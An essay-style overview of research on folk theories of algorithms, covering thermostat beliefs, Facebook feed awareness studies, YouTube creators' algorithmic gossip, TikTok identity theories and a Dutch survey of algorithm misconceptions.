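# Folk theories of algorithms: what people believe about systems they cannot inspect, and how those beliefs shape their reactions

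## What a folk theory of an algorithm is

A folk theory is an informal causal explanation of how a system works that people without expert knowledge use to guide what they do. Folk theories of algorithms explain the software that ranks people's posts, grades their exams, sorts their job applications, sets their pay or gives them advice. Hardly any of these people can inspect the software, so they work out how it operates from what they notice, what others tell them and what they know of other machines. Researchers began to study these theories in earnest in the mid-2010s, mostly among Facebook users, but the idea comes from older work in anthropology and psychology on how people explain ordinary things such as motion, illness and home heating.

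### Two theories of a thermostat

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton studied how Americans understand their home thermostats. He interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy in general, then held eight interviews, with 12 people in total, mainly about heating and comfort. He also had two years of hourly thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey townhouses, but no interviews with the families who lived there.

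Kempton found two theories. In the feedback theory, which heating engineers favor, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it. The furnace runs at a single speed, so a higher setting only makes it run longer. In the valve theory, the dial controls how fast heat comes out, as a tap controls water. Someone who holds the valve theory and comes home to a cold house has good reason to turn the dial far past the temperature they want, so that the room warms faster, and turn it back later.

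The clearest valve theorist was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, who compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. When he was cold, he might "turn the thing up high" for a while. Sometimes he held back because turning it up felt sinful, and then he set the dial exactly as a believer in feedback would. Behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence of what a person believes. The same problem affects the New Jersey records. One household changed its setting at waking, at noon and in the evening, while another changed it almost every hour that anyone was likely to be awake. Kempton interpreted the second pattern as a result of the valve theory, but admitted that a family quarrel over the temperature could also produce it.

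Kempton estimated from three small samples that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Two of the 12 people in the focused interviews gave the theory in full, and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 houses, 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat all the way up would warm a cold house sooner. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would turn it above the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand.

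The valve theory is wrong about the mechanism, but people who hold it often make good choices about heating. They turn the heat up when the weather gets colder, which is right in the many houses where drafts and uneven heating leave some rooms chilly despite the thermostat. Extra heat also makes a person who comes in from outside comfortable sooner, because clothes, walls and furniture warm up more slowly than the air. They also expect, correctly, that a lower setting at night saves fuel. One informant's husband had the better theory of the mechanism, but he wrongly argued that reheating the house in the morning would use up whatever the night had saved, because he lacked a second theory about how houses lose heat. Kempton suspected that converting everyone to the feedback theory might waste more energy than it saved, although the valve theory also leads people to adjust the dial needlessly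 and forget to turn it back.

A folk theory can be judged separately on whether it matches the mechanism and whether it serves the person who holds it. Experts tend to apply the first test. A further condition is that people act on the theory at all. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* tracked the radiator settings in 47 English flats for a year, and in about a quarter of them the residents rarely or never touched the controls.

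### The terms

To a computer scientist, an algorithm is a planned sequence of instructions for a computer to carry out. A thermostat's rule, which turns the heating on below the set temperature and off at that temperature, is about as short as an algorithm gets. Facebook users who complain about "the algorithm" generally mean something much broader, including the ranking rules, the data, the parts the system has learned and often the company's decisions.

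A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot. A social media feed is even less visible than that, because users cannot see the posts that the ranking left out or most of the data that went into it.

Kempton justified both words in the term "folk theory". The theory is "folk" because a group shares it and its members learn it from daily experience or from one another. It is a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. A complaint about one post that nobody liked is not a folk theory, but the belief that posts with several pictures reach more people is close to one.

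A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, and it is good to the extent that it predicts what the system does. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI to its users, adds that a good one also lets people simulate the system in their heads and know its limits. A folk theory differs mainly in being shared. Bill has a mental model of the particular furnace in his parents' house, but the valve theory is a folk theory because strangers in Michigan, Wales and Massachusetts seem to hold it. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) complain in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* that researchers often ignore this distinction. They add that interviews, drawings and prediction tests each rest on a different idea of what a mental model is, which makes the results hard to compare.

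The "algorithmic imaginary" is a wider notion, coined by the media scholar Taina Bucher (2016) in *The algorithmic imaginary*. It covers how people think about what algorithms are, how they function and what they should be, as well as what this thinking leads people to do. Between October 2014 and June 2015, Bucher searched Twitter for remarks about the Facebook algorithm, wrote to 47 of the people who had made them and interviewed 25 by email. One was Lena, a New York graduate student and Democrat, whose feed was full of conservative posts, apparently from people she had known at school in rural Texas. Lena was annoyed and thought the algorithm should do better. That annoyance and the opinion about what the algorithm should do are part of the imaginary, but not of a mental model. Bucher also stressed that the imaginary affects the software. People click and post according to what they believe,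 and a ranking system that learns from clicks changes in response, whereas a thermostat stays the same whatever its owner believes. Everyone in Bucher's sample had already tweeted about the algorithm, so the interviews cannot show how many people think about it at all.

Researchers disagree about whether these beliefs are coherent enough to be called theories. According to Keil (2010), in *Feasibility of Folk Science*, psychologists who write about intuitive theories assume that they are coherent, consistent and predictive, somewhat like scientific theories. The education researcher Andrea diSessa argued instead that people have a loose collection of fragments, which they apply to whatever situation calls them to mind. Kempton saw more connection than that in his interviews but conceded that "theory" may be too strong a word. When pressed to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off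 during the night, Bill, for example, worked out that some sophisticated thermostats must regulate themselves. Seven months later he said he had forgotten the idea and had probably gone back to using his own thermostat as before.

People can also hold rival explanations at the same time. *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission* describes how a person may use one explanation for part of a phenomenon and another for the rest, combine the two without saying how they connect, or join them into a single causal story, such as that a witch can put someone in the way of a virus. Training does not remove the older ideas. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* cites a finding that expert biologists under time pressure fall back on the intuition that plants are not alive, along with similar findings for physical scientists.

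People bring existing assumptions to their folk theories. The psychologist Susan Gelman, who wrote the review *Concepts and Folk Theories* (2011) with Cristine Legare, describes one in Annual Reviews' *An Interview with Susan A. Gelman* (2012). She says everyone is born with an essentialist bias, a readiness to suppose that the members of a category share some hidden nature. She considers this bias useful for learning and sorting concepts, but thinks it should not be applied to social categories such as race and gender.

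### Why people cannot look inside

The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine "thinks"*, distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy. A company hides its ranking formula from competitors and from people who would game it, so that, as Bucher's interviewee Steven said, "nobody outside Facebook really knows". The second is lack of technical skill. A public agency could publish the full code of its benefits formula, and a claimant who cannot program still would not understand it. Thermostats are opaque in this way too, since anyone can take the cover off but few would understand what they saw. The third is complexity that even experts cannot interpret. Burrell's examples include a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, which reads handwritten digits. Its engineers can print out all of those numbers and still be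 unable to explain, in terms another person would accept as a reason, why it took a particular 7 for a 1.

The reason a system is opaque affects what it means to call a folk theory about it wrong. If the system is secret, someone inside the company knows how it works and could confirm or deny what users suspect. If it is too complex to understand fully, the company may be partly guessing too. Kempton could check Bill's account against the engineers' account, but for many modern systems no complete account exists.

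### Three kinds of belief

People's ideas about an algorithm include beliefs about how it works, what it can do and what its owners want. Michael, an independent musician whom Bucher interviewed, firmly believed that a post starts to sink if it attracts no likes, comments or shares in its first ten minutes. He also suspected that Facebook would show only the posts that people had paid to promote, a belief about the company's aims that could be true or false regardless of whether he was right about how the algorithm works.

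Beliefs about what a system can do, or ability beliefs, vary just as widely. Jessa, who had been sleeping on an air mattress in a sublet apartment, saw an advertisement for air mattresses on Facebook and wondered how the algorithm knew. Bucher allows that it may have been coincidence. Albert, who works in advertising, rated algorithms' abilities much lower after a news story reported that Facebook's automatic review of the year had shown a grieving father a picture of his dead daughter. He concluded that an algorithm "can only be as smart as the human who builds it". People often judge what a system can do by what would be hard or easy for a human, a habit known as human projection. Mistakes about ability can cause harm. Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent, an AI system that reads and changes files on its own, cannot open files named in a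 .gitignore, which is a list of files for version-control software to skip. The programmer may therefore send confidential data to an outside company without realising it.

Beliefs about an algorithm's mechanism, ability and aims each need different evidence. Users can roughly test a belief about mechanism by changing what they post and watching what happens. Testing a belief about ability requires measuring performance. Beliefs about aims are harder to test because the evidence is usually in internal documents or known only to insiders, so outsiders have to infer them. Anthony, a Canadian art professor in his sixties, noticed people he had not expected in his feed and began to think that Facebook's management was experimenting with deliberate manipulation. He inferred intentions from an odd output without considering the mechanism. The thermostat is a poor comparison for beliefs about aims,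 because few people suspect a thermostat of serving someone else's interests.

### Whose beliefs

Affected people are all those whose lives an algorithm's output influences, whether or not they chose to use it. Some use its advice, such as a shop manager who reads a sales forecast or a driver who follows a suggested route. They can ignore the advice, compare it with what happens and adjust their trust with repeated use. Others, such as job applicants whom a screening program turns down, did not choose the program and may never hear of it. They see only one result and cannot find out how a different application would have fared. Some people are in both positions, like Michael, who reads the feed that Facebook's ranking puts together for him and depends on the same ranking for how many people hear about his new album.

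Much of the experimental evidence concerns people who use an algorithm's advice, partly because researchers can easily give volunteers a task and a recommendation and record whether they follow it. The people who protest against algorithms are often those the systems make decisions about. Findings about one group may not apply to the other, because a volunteer who wrongly distrusts a forecast loses little and has no reason to ask whose interests it serves.

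### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand how things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002, using a procedure described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

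One likely cause is that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. Ordinary language makes this mistake easier. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of a person trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker, who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves.

This seems at odds with the interviews, where people claimed to know too little. Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats and then laid out a complete theory. Michael had "no clue what the actual algorithm is" but knew exactly how to word a post. The same confusion could produce both results. When people rate their understanding of a device, they count their skill in using it, but when a researcher asks them to explain it, they assume the question is about engineering and discount what they know. Bill said he could not describe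 the thermostat technically, but he answered at once when Kempton asked how it worked in relation to what he did with it. Asking people in a survey how well they understand an algorithm will therefore reveal little about whether they have a theory of it, or how good the theory is.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments, with 240, 327 and 264 participants, in which people explained one thing and then rated their understanding of others as well. Trying to explain how a zipper works led them to claim less knowledge of how snow forms. Because second ratings tend to be lower than first ones anyway, the later two experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing, and the effect held up. These results suggest that at least part of the fall in ratings is a general loss of confidence, whereas the usual account is that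 people discover particular gaps in what they know about the thing they tried to explain. A general loss of confidence would lower people's ratings of their sound theories along with their bad ones.

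## How people notice an algorithm and form a theory about it

People cannot form a theory of an algorithm until they at least suspect that it exists. Algorithmic awareness means knowing that an algorithm is at work and roughly what it does. Kempton's householders could see the thermostat on the wall, but Facebook's ranking has no visible control, and for years many daily users did not know that the site ranked anything.

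### Facebook users who had not noticed the filter

The best-known evidence of this is *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015). The researchers brought 40 Facebook users from in and around Champaign, Illinois, into a laboratory between April and November 2013 (the dates are from Social Science Space). They asked each person to imagine that a friend named Sarah had shared a public story, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five people (62.5%) were sure that it would. They thought that if they missed a post, they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The other 15 knew that Facebook left some posts out.

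The researchers had built a program called FeedVis, which showed everything a person's friends had posted in the past week or less beside the posts that had appeared in the person's feed. Fifteen of the 25 unaware users were very surprised by how much was missing, and one woman compared the experience to waking up in "the Matrix". Eleven discovered that they had misjudged friends by attributing the algorithm's omissions to them. Seven had thought that certain friends never posted, a few that a friend had left Facebook, and some that a friend had hidden posts from them because the two were not close.

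Nineteen of the 40 participants, including some who had known about the filtering, were dissatisfied or angry about the missing posts. Nine said Facebook should not choose for them. When participants could rearrange the results, they moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility, but only 17% of the stories. They seem to have minded the idea of missing a brother or a close friend more than missing what that person had posted. Much of the hidden material was birthday greetings and friends' comments to one another. By the end of the session, 21 participants had come to appreciate the filter.

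Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less so. Twenty-one had started trying to influence what they saw, for example by sorting posts by date or being choosier about what they liked. One woman had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. Another participant felt less snubbed when a post got no response, since friends might never have seen it. The study had no comparison group, about half the participants worked or studied at the local university, and the ten who did not reply may have felt differently.

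Of the 15 people who already knew about Facebook's filter, 12 had noticed that some friends turned up far more often than others, seven had reasoned that there was too much material to show, and three had heard about it from other people or the news. Some had found out in more than one way. Those who knew visited Facebook about 27 times a day on average, against 7 for those who didn't. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, because Facebook shows page managers how many people each post reaches. Years of membership, number of friends and the share of posts hidden made no noticeable difference to whether people knew.

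Eslami and colleagues concluded that people do not learn about an algorithm just by looking at its output, and that without outside help they have to use the site actively. But some of the evidence could also mean that awareness leads to active use. All 15 aware users had adjusted their feed settings, but someone who already knows about a filter has more reason to look for its settings. The evidence from page managers is more convincing, because they had seen figures that other users never see.

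### Who knows now

Awareness has since spread. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found in its *Adults' media use and attitudes report 2025* (2025) that more adults knew about content recommendation algorithms than the year before. *What is an algorithm?* compares 2,117 social media users in Germany and the United States. People in both countries broadly understood that algorithms work automatically, but they thought they did little to affect them, and the Americans described their own part in even more passive terms.

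It is much easier to know that a feed is filtered than to know how. *Forced Feed* (2026), a report by Cybersmile, which campaigns against online abuse, found that many of the 2,000 people in a nationally representative survey felt unaware of how algorithms decide what they see. Education appears to affect how much people know. In a survey of 1,213 people described by Reporterzy.info, which scored knowledge of personalisation from 0 to 1, men aged 35 to 44 with higher education scored 0.812, while people with vocational education scored between 0.661 and 0.672. But the score also includes how much control people feel they have over what they see, so some may have scored low because they were realistic about how little control they had.

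Internet access alone does not make people aware of algorithms. In Norway, where 98% of people are online, a survey summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute still found some users who knew nothing of algorithms and others who were unsure about them. It sorted internet users into six groups: the unaware, the uncertain, the affirmative, the neutral, the sceptical and the critical.

Much less evidence comes from outside Europe and the United States. One study interviewed 30 urban Indians in 2024, most of them upper middle class and living in Delhi. The interviewer avoided the word "algorithm" until the last set of questions, but most participants brought it up themselves. Many were confident that older or less educated Indians didn't know about algorithms, and a few spoke of the ignorant "masses". They may be right, but saying so also marks them as educated, and the sample is too narrow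 to show what the rest of the country knows.

Findings conflict on whether people who know more about algorithms do more about misinformation. Chung and Wihbey (2024), in *The algorithmic knowledge gap within and between countries*, found that people with more knowledge were more inclined to act against it. A later survey of young American adults, *When knowing more means doing less*, found that those with more awareness and knowledge of algorithms worried more about misinformation but were less likely to correct it, possibly because they doubted that correcting it would make a difference.

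### From a surprising output to a theory

A folk theory often begins when someone notices something odd. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) includes a participant's account of a brother whose Instagram recommendations were mostly cats, with some professional wrestling. The brother had no idea why, but the participant looked for a past cause and guessed that the brother must once have liked a post featuring the wrestler John Cena.

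The researchers interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 around a university in the American Midwest about whichever of Facebook, Twitter or Instagram they posted to most. They wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card and asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform decides who sees a post. Twenty-five of the 28 drew on what they had seen on the platform. An exchange student from Singapore decided that location did not matter on Instagram, because posts by friends in the United States did not appear ahead of posts by friends at home. Another participant had noticed a button for hiding similar content and reasoned that Facebook must take content into account. Some reasoned from the company's interests, including one who thought Instagram put celebrities at the top because they made it money.

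Half the participants also used outside sources, such as friends, partners and magazines. DeVito and colleagues report that those who relied only on the platform all had above-average internet skills, while those who relied only on outside sources all had below-average skills. Judging by the numbers, the second group was probably about three people, so this is weak evidence at most.

People then test their guess. A student who had recently arrived from India wanted friends back home to see photos of life in America, but they got little attention. While searching Instagram for a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, the searchable labels attached to posts. The student started using them, got more attention from the right people, and came to believe that hashtags mainly decided how widely a post spread. DeVito and colleagues call this theory "good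 enough" because it does what the student needs. The test was weaker than it looked because hashtags let people find photos by searching, so they could bring in viewers even if the feed's ranking ignored them.

Others checked one source against another. One participant had noticed in high school that strangers' posts appeared on Facebook when a friend had commented on them. Years later, a boyfriend who had read a Reddit post on the subject said that Facebook filtered posts by how often people liked each other's, and this convinced the participant. The agreement is weaker evidence if the Reddit poster had also only watched a feed and guessed.

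To see how readily people revised their theories, the interviewers offered them extra cards naming factors from earlier research. They classed 17 of the 28 theories as malleable and eight as rigid, and could not classify the other three. One participant, who claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of how Facebook's feed worked, tripled the number of factors in their theory. Another stated a theory as fact but called it a guess when challenged. People with rigid theories tended to trust their own observations over what others told them. Some of the flexibility may have been politeness, since participants had some reason to assume that a researcher's cards were relevant.

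### When the platform changes

A theory that works one month may fail the next because companies keep changing their software. For *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) had 25 LGBTQ+ social media users do written and drawing exercises over seven weeks, then interviewed them. Who sees a post can matter a great deal to people who are out to their friends but not to their families.

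All 25 knew that algorithms were at work, but their theories differed in complexity. DeVito distinguishes four levels:

| Level | What the person believes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic awareness | The system does something | One participant called it "internet magic" |
| Causal powers | It has a particular effect | It picks which posts friends see, and in what order |
| Mechanistic fragments | It weighs several factors | Likes, posting time and closeness all count |
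| Mechanistic ordering | The factors work in a certain order | A post with many likes goes to the top of the feed, and any other goes to a niche audience |

A complex theory can still be inaccurate, and DeVito did not compare the theories with the platforms' actual systems.

All of DeVito's participants noticed some changes, and all but three noticed a change that involved an algorithm. DeVito counted any change that participants perceived, whether or not it was real. When asked specifically about algorithmic changes, though, nearly half of the answers described new features instead, such as a different layout. One participant who was getting fewer reactions than five years earlier wrote, "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" Either would explain the drop, and an ordinary user can't tell which did.

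People with simpler theories usually watched and waited, then made small adjustments. One allowed at most an hour for getting used to a change. People at the two higher levels asked around and experimented more. The most elaborate test came from a participant who suspected that Facebook's "love" reaction affected the feed differently from a "like". The participant recruited nine friends. Of the ten, three used only "like", three used only "love", three reacted as they normally would and one did not react at all. They charted how often they saw posts from five other friends, five pages and five groups that they all followed. Using "love" seemed to bring more of these posts. This is a far better test than most users run, because it compares people who behaved differently. Still, each condition had at most three people, their feeds already differed, and they counted the results themselves.

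Whether people tried to adapt depended largely on what DeVito calls platform spirit, a user's sense of what a platform is and what it is for. One participant valued Tumblr as a place for sexual expression and left when it banned pornography and nudity. The same person thought Facebook had lost touch with its mission of connecting people, but kept a reduced presence there because so many contacts used it. A few people with complex theories stayed and tried to work against changes they disliked.

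### Algorithmic gossip

People who earn their living on a platform have more reason to pool what they know. Bishop (2019), in *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, studied British beauty vloggers, who make videos about make-up and their daily lives. Over three years Bishop followed more than 30 of them across several platforms, interviewed ten beauty and lifestyle vloggers, and spoke to nine people who work in the industry around them. Bishop uses "algorithmic gossip" for the theories and strategies about recommendation algorithms that a community works out together to stay visible and keep earning.

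Talking to one another helps creators guess why their views have fallen. Astrid, a lifestyle vlogger, said that she and her friends ask one another, "are you having a terrible week too?" If everyone's views have fallen, YouTube has probably changed something. If only hers have fallen, her latest video is more likely to be the cause.

Creators also collected evidence from fans. Around the start of 2018, many suspected that YouTube had begun filtering the subscription inbox, which had previously shown every new video from the channels a person subscribed to. Rachel Levin, an American vlogger, had already asked her Twitter followers for pictures of their inboxes. She got 41 images, some irrelevant, and Bishop thinks the replies included evidence of a change that YouTube had not confirmed. Fans who answer such a request are hardly typical viewers, but that matters less than usual here because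 the inbox was supposed to contain everything, so a few clear pictures with a video missing are enough to show that something was wrong.

Most gossip is much harder to check. When the vlogger Sophie Eggleton worried publicly that she was putting quantity over quality, another vlogger, Zoe London, reassured her that "the YouTube playbook" had something about rewarding 15 minutes of content a week. Both women's followers now had a precise number and an official-sounding source. YouTube's advice was to "get the audience to like your videos", so creators had little to check the number against.

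Some creators hear more gossip about algorithms than others. The Internet Creators Guild, an organisation for professional creators, sent its members a log of suspected platform changes, but membership cost between $75 and $500 a year. Successful vloggers also had their own closed Facebook groups. Lucy, who was a student when the guild started and could not afford to join, said she never heard about algorithm changes. *Algorithmic experts* (Bishop, 2020) describes self-styled experts who build careers on selling theories of how to become visible on YouTube. These experts have little reason to publicise the cases where their theories failed.

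### How a chance result becomes common knowledge

A group of sensible people can settle on a false theory without anyone lying. Suppose a creator named Maya posts one video a day and moves her posting time from noon to six in the evening. Her last four noon videos got 820, 1,150, 640 and 990 views, an average of 900. Her first four evening videos get 1,400, 760, 2,100 and 940, an average of 1,300, which is 44% higher. She concludes that the algorithm favours the evening.

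Suppose posting time makes no difference. Each of the eight videos would have got the same number of views at either hour, and only luck determined which four came out in the evening. There are 70 ways to divide eight videos into two groups of four, and in 10 of them the evening group averages at least 400 more views. Maya would therefore have had a one-in-seven chance of seeing a rise this large by luck alone.

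Maya belongs to a chat group of 35 creators, who all try posting in the evening and whose views vary as much as hers. On average, five of them will see a rise as large as Maya's, five an equally large fall, and 25 something in between. The five with a rise tell the group. Those with a fall blame the video, and hardly any of the other 25 mention that nothing much happened. A newcomer who scrolls through the chat finds five success stories and no failures.

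If those five went back to noon for four videos and then tried the evening again, on average fewer than one of them would see such a rise a second time. But the evening seems to be working, so they have no reason to go back. Creators are also more likely to change something after a bad run, and bad runs tend to end by themselves.

Maya could do better by tossing a coin each day to choose the hour. If evening posting really raised her views by 10%, she would need about 280 videos at each hour to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. That would take more than a year and a half of daily videos, and YouTube might well change its ranking in the meantime. The 35 creators together could make that many in just over two weeks, but they could test the theory only if they all chose their posting hours by coin toss and reported every result, including those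 that showed no clear effect.

### Theories about whom the algorithm favours

Some folk theories are about how an algorithm treats whole groups of people. For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States about the For You Page, the app's main feed of recommended videos. The participants believed the algorithm suppressed content connected with marginalised identities, including those based on race, body size, disability, class, LGBTQ identity and membership of political or social justice groups. The researchers named this the identity strainer theory, because users pictured the algorithm as letting some identities through and holding others back. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, a study of Black femme creators on TikTok, describes a platform that both holds back these creators' content and pushes them into a few stereotyped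 roles.

Fifteen interviews can show that people hold such a theory, but not whether TikTok does what they suspect. The reasoning behind these theories differs from Maya's. Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger in Bishop's study, pointed out that most, if not all, of the top 50 YouTubers were white and middle class, and that YouTube followed a video with others by people who looked and talked like the person in it. Chance could easily explain a few disappointing videos in one creator's bad month, but it is a poor explanation for a pattern across the top 50.

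The inequality could still have several causes. YouTube could have a rule that puts some creators at a disadvantage. Or viewers could click more often on white creators, and a ranking system that learns from clicks would then promote those creators further without any rule about race. In that case, Victory would be right that the algorithm makes the inequality worse, even if nobody at YouTube intended it. White creators may also have started with more money and better connections. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare how the system treats similar videos by different people, which YouTube is in a much better position to do than Victory.

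A person's identity also affects whether they look for a cause. The vloggers who told Bishop about good experiences with the algorithm were often white and middle class. They wondered about their success too, and one suspected that YouTube had put her on a list of favoured channels. But a creator whose videos do well has less reason to ask who is missing from the recommendations. Scola Dondo, a Black British vlogger, said that discrimination on YouTube was hard to talk about "because most people don't see it".

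## What people believe about algorithms and how often they are right

People who have never met tend to arrive at the same few theories of an algorithm. It is harder to tell whether those theories are right, because someone has to know how the algorithm works, and that can change.

### Ten theories of one news feed

Several of the researchers who built FeedVis went on to study how people thought Facebook's ranking worked. For *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016), they interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative displays of what the ranking had done to their feeds. They counted ten theories, and Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* gives an example of each:

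| Theory | What participants believed |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see. One user liked posts and then hid them, to avoid hearing about the subject all the time |
| Global popularity | The more people like or comment on a post, the more people get to see it |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than a post with a photo or video |
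| Narcissus | You see more of people who resemble you, such as others from your rugby group |
| Original content | A photo you upload yourself spreads further than one you share from another page |
| Control panel | Your own settings decide. One user had hidden daily horoscopes and thought this kept similar posts away |
| Loud and quiet friends | Friends who post constantly bury the others, so someone could fill a feed by pasting "free the penguins" over and over |
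| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing. One user took friends' very liberal posts as a sign that it had detected his politics |
| Fresh blood | New friends appear more often |
| Randomness | Facebook shows perhaps 20% of a friend's posts and picks them at random |

The displays contained what the researchers call seams, visible hints about what the software is doing, which let people develop theories quickly. For example, one participant came up with the fresh blood theory after seeing a friend in a column of people whose posts Facebook mostly showed, and remembering that the two had only recently connected. But when people make up a theory within minutes to explain an unfamiliar display, they may not have held it before and may not act on it later.

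The researchers also asked participants how they would change what they saw. People drew on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and control panel, both of which give the user something to do. Eight of the 40 could not think of any way to change their feeds. When asked how she would get Facebook to show her a cousin's story, one woman answered, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

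Nobody could say with confidence which of the ten theories were right, because Facebook did not publish its formula. Most large platforms today rank posts by some mix of likes, shares, comments, views and the time people spend looking, and they commonly favour newer posts, according to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026). The personal engagement and global popularity theories are therefore probably right, though incomplete. They are also compatible, since one formula can count both a user's own clicks and everyone else's. The randomness theory is probably wrong, but a ranking that weighs many things users cannot see would look random to them.

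The Eye of Providence theory is an ability belief, and a survey of 292 American Facebook users in late 2019 gives some evidence on it. Respondents looked up the advertising categories Facebook had assigned them. About 48% thought the categories described them accurately, and 28% thought they did not. Facebook had categorized one white woman as a black man, and it had listed motherhood and cats as interests of a respondent who had no children and hated cats. Facebook's inferences were evidently less accurate than some people had assumed. But respondents saw only what the company chose to display, and one guessed that it knew a lot more.

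### Similar theories elsewhere

To test how common such theories are, researchers in Germany interviewed 30 internet users, identified five theories, and turned them into 19 statements that stayed close to what the participants had said. They then presented the statements to 331 people, chosen to reflect the German population in age, gender and education. Four theories were widespread. They concerned companies' economic interests, a person's own interactions, popularity, and sorting into categories. The fifth, which the researchers called "algorithmic thinking", credits algorithms with abilities that the researchers considered beyond them. It had little support, and they suggested that this exaggeration was the likely reason.

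That explanation depends on people recognising an exaggeration. But in a Dutch survey from 2019, more than half of the respondents agreed that algorithms reason as well as humans do. A simpler possibility is that the theory was never common. In a set of 30 interviews, two or three people with an unusual idea can look like a pattern, and a follow-up survey is meant to check whether it is one. The wording may also matter, because someone can believe that an algorithm works out what they like and still reject a statement that it thinks.

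French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, studied beliefs about algorithms indirectly. They collected metaphors for the Facebook feed and Twitter from 3,375 people, then ran two more surveys, with 1,547 and 1,597 people, to see which metaphors went together. They found four theories for both sites: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box. Software that helps people find what they like has to record what they like, so the first two theories could describe the same program. People who hold these two theories may disagree less about how the feed works than about whether they want it to work that way, which evidence about the code would not settle.

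In a more recent study, Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, interviewed 20 active Instagram users of various ages and nationalities. They started from five theories in earlier Norwegian research, in which people saw algorithms as confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. All five turned up on Instagram as well, and Prenga and Horneber added three more:

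- **Controllable:** users can influence or manage what the algorithm shows them.
- **Representative:** a feed reflects its owner's interests and identity, so people also use feeds to understand one another.
- **Influential:** the algorithm shapes what people perceive, think and do.

Prenga and Horneber regard the three as distinctive of highly personalised platforms, but they are not entirely new. The Facebook users with the control panel theory already believed that they could manage their feeds, and the man who thought Facebook had detected his politics already treated his feed as a reflection of himself.

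The belief that users can control a feed is one of the easier ones to test. Users have told researchers that pressing TikTok's "Not Interested" button fails to stop the app from recommending similar videos, some of them potentially damaging. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) examines TikTok's controls with sock puppets, which are accounts that researchers run as if they were ordinary users. It also points out that such tests can be hard to interpret, because the button might have a detectable effect that is much smaller than users expect. A user who said that the button did nothing would then be wrong, but one who said that it did not do what it promised could well be right. Even a clear result may not last, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found, as its subtitle indicates, that such tests of the app were hard to reproduce and that their findings were valid only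 for a short time.

### A Dutch test and its answer key

*Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context* (Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese, 2021) is the most direct attempt to count false beliefs. Between 19 July and 9 August 2019, 2,106 people in the Netherlands judged whether five statements about algorithms in the media were true or false. The sample represented the Dutch population by age, gender, education and region, although only 35% of the people contacted took part. Zarouali and colleagues counted "true" as the wrong answer to all five. In the table, lower education means primary school or less, and higher education means anything beyond secondary school. The last column is a reassessment for 2026.

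| Statement | All who said "true" | Lower education | Higher education | Is "false" still correct in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms are completely independent, without human influence | 54% | 63% | 44% | Yes |
| Algorithms are always neutral and free of bias | 53% | 68% | 31% | Yes |
| Algorithms can solve every problem in society | 44% | 59% | 21% | Yes |
| Algorithms have the same level of critical reasoning and intelligence as humans | 54% | 65% | 39% | It depends on the system and the task |
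| Algorithms will replace human workers in the media sector | 64% | 71% | 53% | Nobody can say without a number and a date |

Education made the largest difference to how often people were wrong. Women were wrong more often than men on every statement, most clearly on whether algorithms can solve every problem (53% against 35%). People aged 55 and over were wrong more often than those under 35 on four of the five statements, but the age groups hardly differed on the one about media jobs. Among people who got all five wrong, 74% said they had no source of information about algorithms, compared with 20% of those who got none wrong. People who had learned from the media or their own experience tended to make fewer mistakes, while those who relied on friends and family made slightly more.

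The survey's format may have exaggerated some of these differences. "False" was always the correct answer, so a person who tends to agree with survey statements would get every question wrong without holding any of the five beliefs. People who know nothing about a subject have little besides that tendency to base an answer on, so some of the 74% may have agreed out of politeness or haste.

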